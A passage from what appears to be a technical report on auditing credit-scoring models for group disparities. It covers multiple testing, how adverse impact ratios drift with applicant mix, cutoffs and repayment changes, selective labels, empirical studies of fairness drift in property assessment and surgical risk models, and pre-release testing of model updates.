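So far the lender has run one test on one group. If it compares five protected groups on four measures, it will run 20 tests. Suppose the model has no disparities and each test has a 5% false alarm rate. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The tests share applicants, so the true figure will differ, but a single failure among 20 is weak evidence of a problem.

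A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, that leaves 0.25% for each, and the chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.75 in the example lender's data falls from 39% to about 8%. Equivalence tests need no such correction if the lender must pass all 20, because a noncompliant lender passes overall only if it wrongly passes every test it should fail. But a compliant lender with a 91% chance of passing each test would pass all 20 only about 15% of the time if the tests were independent.

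Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller. If 30 of the example lender's applicants are older Black women and it approves 15 of them, the ratio is 0.833 again, but the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 1.19. Ferrara objects to fixed thresholds for this reason and adds that they can miss real disparities in large groups. The proposed remedy uses conventional tests for large groups and Bayesian estimates for small ones, and calculates the smallest disparity the data could reveal for each group size. Below that limit, an auditor should report that the data are insufficient to determine whether a disparity exists.

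Testing a model on more fairness measures can also guarantee that it fails at least one. Unless a score predicts perfectly, it cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration across groups that repay at different rates, as the textbook chapter *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring* explains. On the earlier assumptions, 80% of the example lender's control applicants and 75% of its protected applicants would repay, so with enough data, any real model the lender used would fail at least one of these two tests.

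Lenders have no common list of fairness tests. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, found that lenders covered by the credit laws all had fair lending teams but tested in widely different ways. Huang and Hooker recommend choosing the groups, measure, margin and sample size before looking at the data. They also recommend collecting all the model's outputs within a short window and recording the model version, so that an update does not split the sample. An examiner who receives one favourable ratio should ask when the lender chose that measure and how many others it calculated.

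## How group disparities change between tests

Even if the example lender's ratio of 0.833 had no sampling error in January and no mistakes about anyone's race, it could fall to 0.733 by June without any change to the model. Different people may apply, the lender may move its cutoff, or one group's ability to repay may change. The lender's own decisions also affect who applies later and how much it knows about them. Some of these changes lower the ratio, while others leave it at 0.833 and make another measure worse.

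### A different mix of applicants

Suppose half of the 600 protected applicants have salaried jobs and half do gig work, such as driving for a delivery app. The lender approves 70% of the salaried applicants and 30% of the gig workers, or 210 + 90 = 300 in all. Six months later, gig workers make up 65% of the protected applicants. At the same rates, the lender approves 147 of the 210 salaried applicants and 117 of the 390 gig workers, or 264 in all. The protected group's approval rate has fallen from 50% to 44% and the ratio from 0.833 to 0.733, even though the model and cutoff would give every applicant the same decision as in January.

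The effect depends on what happens to the control group. Suppose three quarters of control applicants are salaried and the lender approves them at the same 70% and 30% rates. It then approves 60% of them overall, and the whole disparity comes from the mix of jobs. If a downturn moves 15 in every 100 applicants in both groups from salaried to gig work, the approval rates fall to 54% and 44%. The gap stays at 10 points and the ratio falls only slightly, to 0.815.

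A lender can check this explanation by calculating approval rates for each type of job. If the rates are still 70% and 30%, the mix changed and the approval rule did not. The four-fifths rule makes some allowance for such changes in hiring. Under its text, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made a group's applicants untypical. For example, advertising in a new community can lower an employer's ratio.

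### A stricter cutoff

Suppose that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. A single cutoff that approves 60% of the control group and 50% of the protected group implies that the protected group's average score is 0.253 standard deviations lower. The control group's approval rate then determines the protected group's:

Protected approval rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(control approval rate) − 0.253)

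Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the average, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share back into the number of standard deviations.

| Control group approved | Protected group approved | Adverse impact ratio | Approval gap (points) | Protected refusal rate ÷ control refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.8% | 0.94 | 5.2 | 1.52 |
| 75% | 66.3% | 0.88 | 8.7 | 1.35 |
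| 60% | 50.0% | 0.83 | 10.0 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 21.8% | 0.73 | 8.2 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 6.2% | 0.62 | 3.8 | 1.04 |

If the lender tightens its cutoff until it approves 30% of control applicants, the ratio drops to 0.73 while the gap narrows to about 8 percentage points. A regulator relying on the ratio would conclude that fairness had worsened, while the lender could report the gap and claim an improvement. Both calculations are correct. The ratio means that a protected applicant now has about 73% of a control applicant's chance of a loan. The gap determines how many fewer loans the protected group receives than it would at the control group's approval rate, which is 60 per 600 applicants under the old cutoff and 49 under the new one. An examiner comparing snapshots from before and after a cutoff change should ask for both groups' approval rates.

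Real scores do not follow perfect bell curves, so the exact figures will differ. Applicants may also react to the cutoff. In a theoretical model of competitive selection, *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) finds that applicants' behaviour amplifies disparities when selection is very strict, such as when one applicant in ten succeeds.

The gap in approval rates among people who would repay also depends on the cutoff. It is zero if the lender approves everyone or no one, and it widens at cutoffs in between. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) simulated lending with US credit bureau records in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*. At the most profitable cutoff, the lender approved 91% of creditworthy people in better-off neighbourhoods and 85% in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. The simulation assumed that one default wipes out the profit on four good loans.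 That figure may be six for a typical prime credit card portfolio, so a lender using the same scores for a different product would choose a different cutoff and get a different gap.

### Changes in repayment

Suppose a large employer closes and the share of protected applicants who would repay falls from 75% to 60%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* assumes that good borrowers in a group still look like earlier good borrowers, and bad ones like earlier bad ones. The approval rate is then:

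Approval rate = (share who would repay × approval rate among them) + (share who would not × approval rate among them)

The example lender approves 60% of the protected applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. When the share who would repay falls from 75% to 60%, the group's approval rate falls from 50% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%) to 44% (0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 20%). The ratio of the groups' approval rates is then 0.733, the same as when more gig workers applied, but the gap in approval rates among people who would repay stays at 7.5 points.

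The same paper proves that if a useful model approves two groups equally often, it can't keep doing so after their repayment shares change, unless the changes offset each other. By the same arithmetic, the example lender's gap would have stayed at 10 points only if the control group's share of good borrowers had also fallen, from 80% to 64%.

The link between features and repayment can also change for one group. Suppose gig work becomes steadier in a way that none of the model's inputs capture, and 225 of the 300 refused protected applicants would now repay instead of 180. The same people apply with the same scores, so the lender makes the same decisions and its ratio is still 0.833. But 495 protected applicants would now repay, and the lender approves only 270 of them (54.5%). The gap in approval rates among people who would repay has grown from 7.5 to 13 points. Calibration has also worsened,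 because refused protected applicants would now repay 75% of the time and refused control applicants 65%. The lender can't see any of this in its loan book, because it didn't lend to the refused applicants.

If protected applicants' finances get worse instead, so that 240 of the approved and 150 of the refused would repay, the loan book will eventually show the change. The table compares these cases.

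| Change in the protected group | Adverse impact ratio | Approval gap (points) | Gap among people who would repay (points) | Repayment among approved protected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 10 | 7.5 | 90% |
| Fewer good borrowers, who look the same as before | 0.733 | 16 | 7.5 | 82% |
| Refused applicants become better risks | 0.833 | 10 | 13.0 | 90% |
| All become worse risks with the same scores | 0.833 | 10 | 6.0 | 80% |

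In the last row, the gap among people who would repay has narrowed only because protected applicants are in more trouble.

A lender may know that its model misjudges one group's risk and still be unable to correct the error directly. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found that the online platform's model, which underestimated Black borrowers' risk, also overestimated women's. Adding race and gender to a model built from the platform's data corrected both errors, but US law forbids lenders to do that.

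Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, simulated 2,000 loan applicants to study a shift of this kind. At first, only income determined who should get a loan, and age was unrelated to income. The researchers then made older people poorer on average and made the correct decision depend on age as well as income. The original model, which gave age a weight of 0.011 and income a weight of 9.347, became less accurate and less fair on the new applicants. Refitting it for accuracy made it less fair, and refitting it for fairness made it less accurate.

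### When a decision changes the outcome

A model can also become unfair although the people it scores stay exactly the same. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, start from the fact that decisions affect outcomes. A person's chance of owning a home, for example, depends on whether a lender grants a loan:

P(outcome) = (1 − chance of a loan) × P(outcome without a loan) + chance of a loan × P(outcome with a loan)

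When lenders start using a model, they change who gets loans, so the same kinds of people can have different outcomes than before. Any fairness measure that uses observed outcomes can then change, and it may change more in one group than in the other. The share of people who receive a favourable prediction does not change, because it does not depend on outcomes.

In one example, low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and about an 81% chance with one. The model predicts that none of them will become homeowners. Lenders at first approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups, and the prediction is right about 55% of the time in each. The lenders then raise the approval rate for low-income applicants in the poorer group to about 90%. The prediction is now right only 24% of the time in that group and still 55% of the time in the other. The model met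 the standard of equal predictive values in training but now fails it, because lenders approved more loans in the poorer group for people it predicted would not become homeowners.

The argument makes two main assumptions. The first is that each person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person, so one borrower's loan does not affect another borrower's outcome. The second is that the population stays the same, both in its features and in what each person would do with and without a loan. This assumption is deliberately generous, to show that the measures change even when the population does not. It also leads to Mishler and Dalmasso's proposed remedy, which is to measure fairness by what would happen to everyone under one fixed decision.

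The example lender's gap among people who would repay is already a measure of that kind, because it is defined by who would repay if they got the loan. The argument therefore doesn't undermine the definition, although nobody can observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. The argument is a bigger problem for credit bureau scores. In the data behind the simulation in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, people are good risks if they did not fall 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 months, and getting or being refused a new loan can affect that result.

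Mishler and Dalmasso find that error rates change while the rate of favourable predictions stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* finds that the rate of favourable predictions changes while error rates stay the same. Both findings are correct under their own assumptions. Mishler and Dalmasso assume that applicants' features stay the same while outcomes change, whereas the other paper assumes that the features of good and bad borrowers stay the same while the number of each changes. An examiner can partly distinguish the two situations by comparing applicants' features at the two dates. If a score and an unchanged cutoff decide every case, approval rates can change only if the features have changed.

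### Outcomes that the lender never sees

A lender's refusals also affect the data it will use for its next test. The public records of LendingClub, a US online lending platform, contain 53,367 loans from 2012 with known outcomes and 337,277 rejected applications from that year. Repayment is unknown for the rejected applications, which make up 86% of the total. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), LendingClub lent to none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 (46% of the total), so the records contain no loans in that score range. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants alone systematically misrepresent the accuracy and fairness of credit models.

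Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a gap of zero among approved applicants does not imply a gap of zero among all of them. For the gap among people who would repay, the result is always zero, because every person in the sample got a loan. A lender can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but this adds an error to each group's estimated share of good borrowers:

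Error in the estimate = refusal rate × average prediction error among refused applicants

Suppose the example lender predicts that 50% of its refused protected applicants would repay when the true figure is 60%, and gets the control group right. It then underestimates the share of good borrowers in the protected group by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and counts 420 people who would repay instead of 450. Its approval rate among them appears to be 64.3%, and the gap between the groups appears to be 3.2 points instead of 7.5. Underestimating repayment among the people it refused makes the lender look fairer. A stricter cutoff increases the error. If the lender refused 78% of protected applicants, the same 10-point mistake would lower the estimated share of good borrowers by 7.8 points.

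Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the prediction error from earlier approved applicants, weighted to resemble the refused ones. This works only if some people similar to the refused applicants got loans. For applicants with credit scores below 660, the weights could not be calculated from LendingClub's 2012 records. To use this method, a lender in that position would have to approve some applicants below its cutoff, which costs money and leaves some borrowers with debts they cannot repay.

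### Applicants who come back

Approval can help or harm a borrower's later chances of getting a loan. Suppose a borrower's score in the simulation in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* rises by 50 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. On average, the loan raises the score only if the borrower's chance of repaying is above 150 ÷ (50 + 150) = 75%. An applicant with a 70% chance would lose 10 points on average. A lender that relaxed its cutoff to approve such applicants from one group would improve its ratio this year but might lower that group's scores next year.

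The effect can also run the other way if repayment improves borrowers' scores enough, because people just below the lender's break-even point then become better customers after a first loan. In the simulation, policies that gave fairness only a little weight did worse in the long run than some policy that gave it more, matching or beating them on both the lender's losses and fairness. These policies set a separate cutoff for each race, so a US lender could not lawfully copy them. The model also assumes that everyone applies again and that a given score always means the same chance of repayment.

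An error-rate measure can improve because refusals harm the people refused. If refusal left 50 of the example lender's 180 refused good borrowers unable to repay, those 50 would no longer count as people who would repay, and the gap would disappear even though the lender had made no more loans.

### How far a disparity can move

If the applicants can change only so much, the disparity can change only so much. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove a limit for a fixed model and cutoff:

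Later approval gap ≤ earlier gap + √[a₁(1 − a₁) × V₁] + √[a₂(1 − a₂) × V₂]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two groups' approval rates at the time of the test. V measures how much a group's mix of applicants has changed. To calculate it, an analyst divides each applicant type's later share of the group by its earlier share, then takes the variance of these ratios across the earlier applicants.

In the gig work example, the salaried share falls from 50% to 35%, a factor of 0.7, and the gig share rises from 50% to 65%, a factor of 1.3. The variance V of these factors is 0.09. The control group does not change, so its V is zero. The square root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.09 is 0.15, or 15 points, so the limit is 10 + 15 = 25 points, compared with an actual gap of 16. The limit is loose because it covers the worst case, in which the lender approves all the types that became rarer and refuses all the types that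 became more common. The lender in the example approved 70% of salaried applicants and 30% of gig applicants.

Chen and colleagues prove a tighter limit for changes in the share of good borrowers. If the protected group's share changes by at most 15 points and the control group's doesn't change, the gap can grow by at most 0.15 × (60% − 20%) = 6 points, as it did in the earlier example. If both shares may change by up to 15 points, the limit on the gap rises to 21.6 points. The actual gap can be smaller because the formula ignores the direction of the changes. If both shares fall by 15 points, for example, the gap is only 10.4 points.

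Another test compared the limits with US census data on 1.6 million people, using simple models that predicted who earned more than $50,000. For a model trained on one state's 2014 data and applied to the same state in 2018, the limit was higher than the real change in the gap between men and women, but of the same order of magnitude. For models trained in one state and applied in another, the limit on the gap was useful only for some cutoffs.

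A lender would struggle to use such a limit as evidence of compliance. It can calculate V only once it knows who applied later, and by then it can run its model on those applications and calculate the new ratio directly. Until it has them, it has to guess V, perhaps from the largest change in past years. If it opens in a region with types of applicant it has never served, their earlier share is zero and the formula gives no limit. The tighter result also depends on good and bad borrowers looking the same as before, which the lender cannot check until loans mature and can never check for the people it refuses.

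The limit may also be too loose to help. The example lender must approve at least 48% of protected applicants to keep its ratio at or above 0.80. To guarantee this using the formula, the lender would have to promise that gig workers would make up between 48% and 52% of the group, although the ratio would actually stay above 0.80 until they reached 55%.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, offer a method that allows for new types of applicant. It measures the distance between two populations as the average amount people's features would have to change to turn one population into the other. It then calculates the largest disparity possible within a chosen distance of the test data. But the method keeps each group's share of good borrowers fixed, so it excludes the change that lowered the example lender's ratio from 0.833 to 0.733. The lender also has to choose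 the distance. An examiner who receives a certificate based on this method should ask how the lender chose the distance and whether later applicants stayed within it. The lender can check whether they did only by collecting much of the data that a new test would need.

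## Changes in fairness measured in deployed systems

Arithmetic shows that the example lender's ratio could fall from 0.833 to 0.733, but finding out how far disparities move in practice requires years of measurements on the same system, which few researchers have. The most detailed studies concern property tax and surgery. Lending studies are fewer and weaker, and several rely on simulated changes.

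### One valuation model in three areas

In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the county assessor estimates each home's value, and the owner's property tax bill is proportional to that estimate. The tax is fair if homes of equal market value have equal assessments. For years the assessor's office valued cheap homes at a larger fraction of their market price than expensive homes, so owners of cheap homes paid a higher effective tax rate.

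Until 2018 the office used a separate linear regression for each township and then adjusted many values by hand, without documenting why. A new assessor replaced this with one machine-learning model and much richer data on buildings and locations. The office revalues a third of the county each year, so the new model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) used this schedule to compare one model's effects in three housing markets.

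Liu measures unfairness as the slope of a line fitted to homes that sold in the same township and quarter:

ln(assessed value ÷ sale price) = a + slope × ln(sale price)

If the office valued every home at the same fraction of its price, the slope would be zero. A negative slope means the office over-assessed cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Chicago's slope in 2020 was −0.43, so if one home sold for half as much as another, its ratio of assessed value to price was typically about 35% higher (2^0.43 = 1.35). At a slope of −0.21, the ratio would be about 16% higher. Even unbiased assessments produce a somewhat negative slope, because a home whose owner sells cheaply in a hurry looks over-assessed. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

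In Chicago the slope rose by an average of 0.216 over the two years after the new model arrived, which removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes. In Liu's example, the assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about 19%, or $39,000, relative to that of a $543,000 home. If the whole change went to the cheaper home, its owner would save about $660 a year in tax. The typical error in assessed values fell from 40% of the sale price to 28%. Owners of expensive homes appealed more often and won more often, but the gain was just as large after appeals.

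The suburbs had no such gain. In the north, the model raised the slope by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.03, so the change may be due to chance. Assessments there were already fairly accurate, with a typical error of 17%, so the model had little to correct. In the south, where the slope had once been as steep as Chicago's, the estimated effect was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.033. An auditor's conclusion about fairness would therefore have depended on the area studied, with a large improvement in Chicago and none in the suburbs.

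### How certain the Chicago result is

The main analysis covers 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022, but the county has only three reassessment areas, and only one of them, Chicago, switched to the new model in 2021. Anything else that happened only in Chicago that year could look like an effect of the model. When Liu's calculation allows for this, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this large if the model had no effect) is 0.03 with an adjustment for neighbourhoods' racial make-up and 0.08 without it. Treating the county's 38 townships as separate pieces of evidence gives a p-value below 0.01, but the office did not switch them one at a time.

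Liu also treated each of the three areas in turn as the one that had switched. Chicago's change was the largest, but with three areas, the one that actually switched would rank first by chance a third of the time, so this check cannot produce a p-value below 0.33.

Other evidence makes the direction of the change convincing, though its size is less certain. The slope jumped in the quarter when the new values took effect and stayed up for the next two years, whereas a gradual shift in house prices would have changed it gradually. The new assessor's first two reassessments, which did not use the new model, changed the slope by 0.00 and by at most 0.05. Applying the old and new values to the same 2021 sales, without a comparison area, gives a rise of 0.19.

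Liu also cannot say which part of the reform produced the gain. In 2021 the office added a step that shifted the predictions for each fifth of a township's homes towards recent sale prices, to protect owners of cheap homes, but it dropped the step in later years. The slope for Chicago's values was −0.44 in 2018, −0.20 in 2021 with the step, and −0.29 in 2024 without it. About two thirds of the improvement therefore remained without the extra step.

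The results on race depend on whether the analyst adjusts for price. Before the reform, among Chicago homes that sold for the same price, those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower assessments. The new model reduced this advantage, although the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.12). But homes in those neighbourhoods are often cheap, so their owners also gained from the flatter price slope. Without the adjustment, the neighbourhoods with the largest minority populations had the highest assessments relative to price in 2018 and 2019. From 2021, their assessments relative to price were generally lower than those in the neighbourhoods with the smallest minority populations. Much of that reversal had already happened in 2020, when the county cut assessments to allow for the pandemic.

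### Disparities that moved while the values stood still

Because the office sets values for three years at a time, Liu could also measure how fairness changed while the assessments stayed the same. In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 when the office set new values in 2017 and −0.38 by 2020, although the office had not changed any values in between. Prices in cheap neighbourhoods had risen faster than elsewhere, so the old assessments were no longer as high relative to what cheap homes were worth.

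The table gives the slope at the start and end of each three-year cycle, followed by the slope under the next reassessment, calculated from the same sales as the "three years later" column. A positive change means the tax became fairer.

| Area | Values set in | Slope when set | Slope three years later | Change | Slope with the next values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2015 | −0.524 | −0.525 | 0.00 | −0.443 |
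| Chicago | 2018 | −0.443 | −0.394 | +0.05 | −0.204 |
| Chicago | 2021 | −0.204 | −0.263 | −0.06 | −0.288 |
| Northern suburbs | 2016 | −0.249 | −0.233 | +0.02 | −0.228 |
| Northern suburbs | 2019 | −0.228 | −0.230 | 0.00 | −0.210 |
| Northern suburbs | 2022 | −0.210 | −0.295 | −0.09 | −0.194 |
| Southern suburbs | 2017 | −0.463 | −0.379 | +0.08 | −0.356 |
| Southern suburbs | 2020 | −0.356 | −0.385 | −0.03 | −0.432 |

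Fairness improved in three of the eight cycles, worsened in three and barely changed in two. The largest change in either direction was less than half the 0.19 rise that Chicago's 2021 reassessment produced.

Several of these changes could be chance. If the two estimates in each table row are treated as independent, only the decline in the northern suburbs after 2022 is larger than two standard errors. The true standard errors of the changes are probably smaller, because the same townships appear in both years. The well-known southern improvement from −0.46 to −0.38 is about one standard error. The evidence for it is stronger when Liu looks only at differences between neighbourhoods, where the slope moved from −0.23 to −0.05. Price records also support it, since by 2022 homes in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods sold for about 2.5 times their 2015 price, against 1.4 times in the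 most expensive fifth.

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Different homes sell each year, and the 2020 pandemic cut, about 10% on average, changed values partway through the cycles that began in Chicago in 2018 and in the northern suburbs in 2019.

An examiner who tested the southern suburbs in 2017 and 2020 would have seen an improvement and might have credited the assessor for it. In the northern suburbs, the office could have reported a slope of −0.21 in 2022, but by 2025 the same values would have given a slope about 40% steeper. The office had done nothing between the two tests in either area, so neither change reflected its work. The next reassessment in the northern suburbs brought the slope back to −0.19.

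The southern reassessment in 2023 went worse. Prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods, which had been rising fastest, grew by only 4% that year, and the new model had set values there at the level prices had reached. On the same 2023 sales, the slope was −0.39 with the old values and −0.43 with the new ones. Liu's explanation is that the market had removed part of the unfairness before the model was introduced, and then moved away from the values the model had learned. The neighbourhood data support both points. Liu does not claim to know why the new values were no more accurate than the old ones, and the test models Liu rebuilt to investigate this are not the ones the county used.

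Prices have also moved ahead of assessments outside Cook County. Liu cites research on Detroit, where the tax burden shifted sharply onto owners of cheap homes because market values fell faster than the city's assessments, and on Philadelphia, where more frequent reassessment made the tax fairer overall but not equally in every neighbourhood. Liu suggests timing audits by how fast prices move rather than by the calendar, but has not tested the idea.

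### Three surgical risk models over ten years

In Cook County, the outputs stayed fixed while the market changed, whereas a lender's model usually keeps scoring new people with the same formula. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of keeping a model fixed as new patients arrive in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. Liu credits them with the term "fairness drift", but an earlier article, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, had already defined it as performance that drifts differently across groups.

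One study used records of 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It trained three models on the 2013 cases, without race as an input, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. It then tested each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men.

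Each model was run in two versions. One stayed as it was in 2013. An automatic procedure monitored the other and adjusted it using recent cases whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes across all patients. The trigger did not use race or sex. The table shows how often the models were adjusted and how the gaps between groups changed.

| Model | Updates in ten years | Accuracy gap by race, never updated | Accuracy gap by sex, never updated | Accuracy gap by sex, with updates | Calibration gap by sex, never updated |
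|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | No trend reported | Widened | Widened less | Narrowed |
| Return to hospital | 6 | Stable | Widened | Close to its original size | No clear trend |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Widened | Widened | Widened as much | Narrowed |

All three models became less accurate over the decade. The hospital-return model lost accuracy at a similar rate for Black and white patients, so the racial gap stayed stable. The pneumonia model lost accuracy faster for Black patients. Updating it improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, generally stayed equally good for Black and white patients whether or not the models were updated, though two of the calibration gaps widened in 2023.

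At the start, the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women, who had fewer complications, so a wider accuracy gap almost certainly means that the models deteriorated more for men. In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed because calibration got worse for men and held steady for women. Updating the model corrected the calibration for men but left a larger gap than in the version that was never updated, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred that version.

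Men accounted for 91% of the operations, which may explain why updates aimed at the whole population suited men best. A lender that retrains its model to improve overall accuracy may likewise serve its largest group best.

These were research models based on a widely used surgical risk calculator. No doctor acted on their predictions, so the study does not show what happened to patients. The quarterly samples of women were small. Davis and colleagues call the work exploratory, and they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 but did not correct for the number of trends they tested. Ceross and Zhu warn against reading such results as proof that updating helps. They say a claim that an update narrowed a gap needs a statistical method suited to that comparison, a margin that counts as a real reduction, and separate results for each group.

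### Fairness algorithms on later data

Developers can also build a model to have small gaps between groups from the start, by changing the training data, penalizing unfairness during training or adjusting the model's outputs after training. In *Is it Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) tested whether seven such methods keep working when the data change, comparing the methods with four ordinary models on five datasets and ten fairness measures.

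None of the seven methods kept both its fairness and its accuracy across all the datasets and measures. Rankings could also reverse over time. On records from a university course, one combination of method and model had the largest gap between groups in favourable predictions in the first two periods and the smallest in the third. A developer who chose a method using the early data would have rejected the one that later had the smallest gap.

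Deho and colleagues also asked whether the amount of drift in each group predicts changes in fairness. They measured how far each group's data had moved since training, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, and took the difference between the groups. In a second university course, the disadvantaged group's data had moved further than the other group's, by 0.15 before the pandemic and by 0.20 during it. One model's gap in error rates was unfavourable to that group in the first period (−0.06) and favourable in the second (+0.07). On another measure, the gap shrank from 0.07 to 0.05 while the difference in drift grew. They conclude that neither the size nor the direction of drift reliably predicts the size or direction of unfairness.

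The data behind that conclusion are weak. The second course had 1,427 students spread over three periods, so chance could explain much of a difference of a few points. Two of the five datasets had no dates, and the researchers created the drift in them with a formula. The results also include evidence against the conclusion, because unfairness was usually higher where the most important features moved a lot and moved much more in one group. It is safer to treat a large difference in drift as a reason to retest a model than as a substitute for retesting.

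The largest dataset in the comparison gave the most stable result. It contained about 320,000 synthetic records modelled on real bank fraud cases, with age as the protected characteristic. The models were trained on the first three months of data and tested on months six and seven. The four most important features barely changed, the difference in drift between age groups was at most about 0.03, and the models showed little unfairness. One method, which penalises unfairness during training, kept error rates close to equal throughout. This was a mild test, however, because it covered a gap of only a few months in a stable market with no recession.

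Census data covering a longer period show a similar pattern. *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Ding and colleagues, tested models trained on 2014 data in later years. Accuracy fell on most tasks, while gaps between groups in true positive rate stayed essentially constant. According to Liu, Schrouff and colleagues showed in 2022 that fairness guarantees from one population can fail in a population that has shifted.

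The gaps likely stayed steady in part because the main task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Wages rise while that threshold stays fixed, so the main change may have been the share of people above it, and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that a change in shares alone does not affect this kind of gap. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) found that census data for 2015 to 2021 differed less between years than between places. A lender that opens in a new state may therefore need a new test sooner than one that has waited a year. A stable gap can still be large enough to violate a fairness requirement.

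### How much of the evidence comes from lending

Neither Liu nor Davis and colleagues studied credit, and fraud detection is a different task from predicting repayment. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes research on changing data in credit scoring as a smaller field than research comparing scoring models. It presents the studies of changing data as work on prediction and reliability rather than on group disparities.

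*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* is the recent credit study that does report group gaps year by year. Its approval gaps by race were small, but they are weak evidence of stability. For each test year, the study trained a new model on all the earlier years, so its results don't show how the gaps would change if a lender left a model unchanged. The paper describes its data as multi-year lending records from 2015 to 2024 without naming the source, and the downturn in the data was simulated.

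*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* monitored 21 combinations of model and dataset for a widening gap, and the models trained on LendingClub loans never set off the alarm. But the researchers set the size of each simulated decline in proportion to the correction they had first made to that model, so the result describes how the alarm behaves and is not evidence that lending is less prone to drift than the other fields. By contrast, Deho and colleagues summarise an older experiment on banking data in which three fairness algorithms no longer produced equal rates of favourable decisions a year later, after the data had drifted for some groups.

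The monitoring of Upstart is still the best evidence from a lending model in real use. The ratio for Black applicants was low in every quarter examined, while the ratio for Hispanic applicants went from favourable to adverse within a year. Relman Colfax also found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants were offered somewhat higher interest rates, but none of the differences was large enough for it to consider meaningful.

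None of these studies follows one unchanged credit model for several years on real applicants whose race is known. Such a study may be possible in US mortgage lending, where lenders record applicants' race. Liu notes that these lenders had to use credit scoring models from the early 2000s until the housing finance regulator approved replacements in 2022. Public mortgage records lack the credit scores and repayment outcomes that the study would need.

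Lenders probably have better evidence than they publish. Some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed check disparities using past lending outcomes, which over a few years would give them a record of drift. Relman Colfax called its monitorship of Upstart unique because Upstart had made so much data available. An examiner who needs to know how much a lender's disparities change between tests should therefore ask for that lender's past quarterly results, labeled by model version, before relying on figures from studies of Chicago house prices or veterans' surgery.

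## Testing a model each time it is updated

The example lender cannot control who applies or how the economy changes, but it decides when to update its model. It can therefore test how an update would affect its adverse impact ratio before using the new version to make decisions. According to Relman Colfax's final report on the monitorship, Upstart tests for disparate impact before every model update.

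### From a proposed change to a release

A lender should first classify the change, because the checks depend on what it alters.

| Change | Example | What the lender should run |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same inputs | Monthly retraining on newer loans | Old and new versions on the same applicants |
| New or altered inputs | Adding the applicant's college | The same comparison, plus a check for proxies |
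| New cutoff or pricing rule | Raising the cutoff from 640 to 660 | The same comparison, reporting both groups' approval rates |
| New rule around the model | A partner bank adds a minimum income | The same comparison on the whole decision process |
| Software change that should not affect decisions | Moving the model to a new server | The same comparison, expecting no changed decisions |

Shortly before the monitorship began, Upstart stopped grouping applicants' colleges by average admission test scores in its model and began using graduates' average income, with an adjustment for colleges it classed as minority-serving. Relman Colfax, the monitor, later tested whether any single input could stand in for race, sex or age. The test could not detect a proxy that the model built by combining several inputs. Some inputs predicted well whether a borrower was 62 or older, which is common because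 many credit records measure lengths of time. The monitor did not find that these inputs predicted repayment because of their link to age. A lender can reduce the risk that an input acts as a proxy for age by capping it, for instance by treating all accounts open for ten years or more alike.

Next, the lender runs recent applications, such as last quarter's, through both the old and new versions, including the cutoff and any rules around the model. This isolates the effect of the update and reduces the influence of chance. If the lender compared approval rates for two separate sets of 600 protected applicants, the difference would typically be off by about 2.9 percentage points. If it scores the same 600 with both versions and 3% of the decisions change, the typical error is at most 0.7 points.

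The lender then counts the changed decisions in each group, separately for each direction. Suppose the example lender gets these results from a proposed update:

| | Control group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 4,000 | 600 |
| Approved by the old version | 2,400 | 300 |
| Newly refused | 30 | 14 |
| Newly approved | 50 | 4 |
| Decisions changed | 80 (2%) | 18 (3%) |
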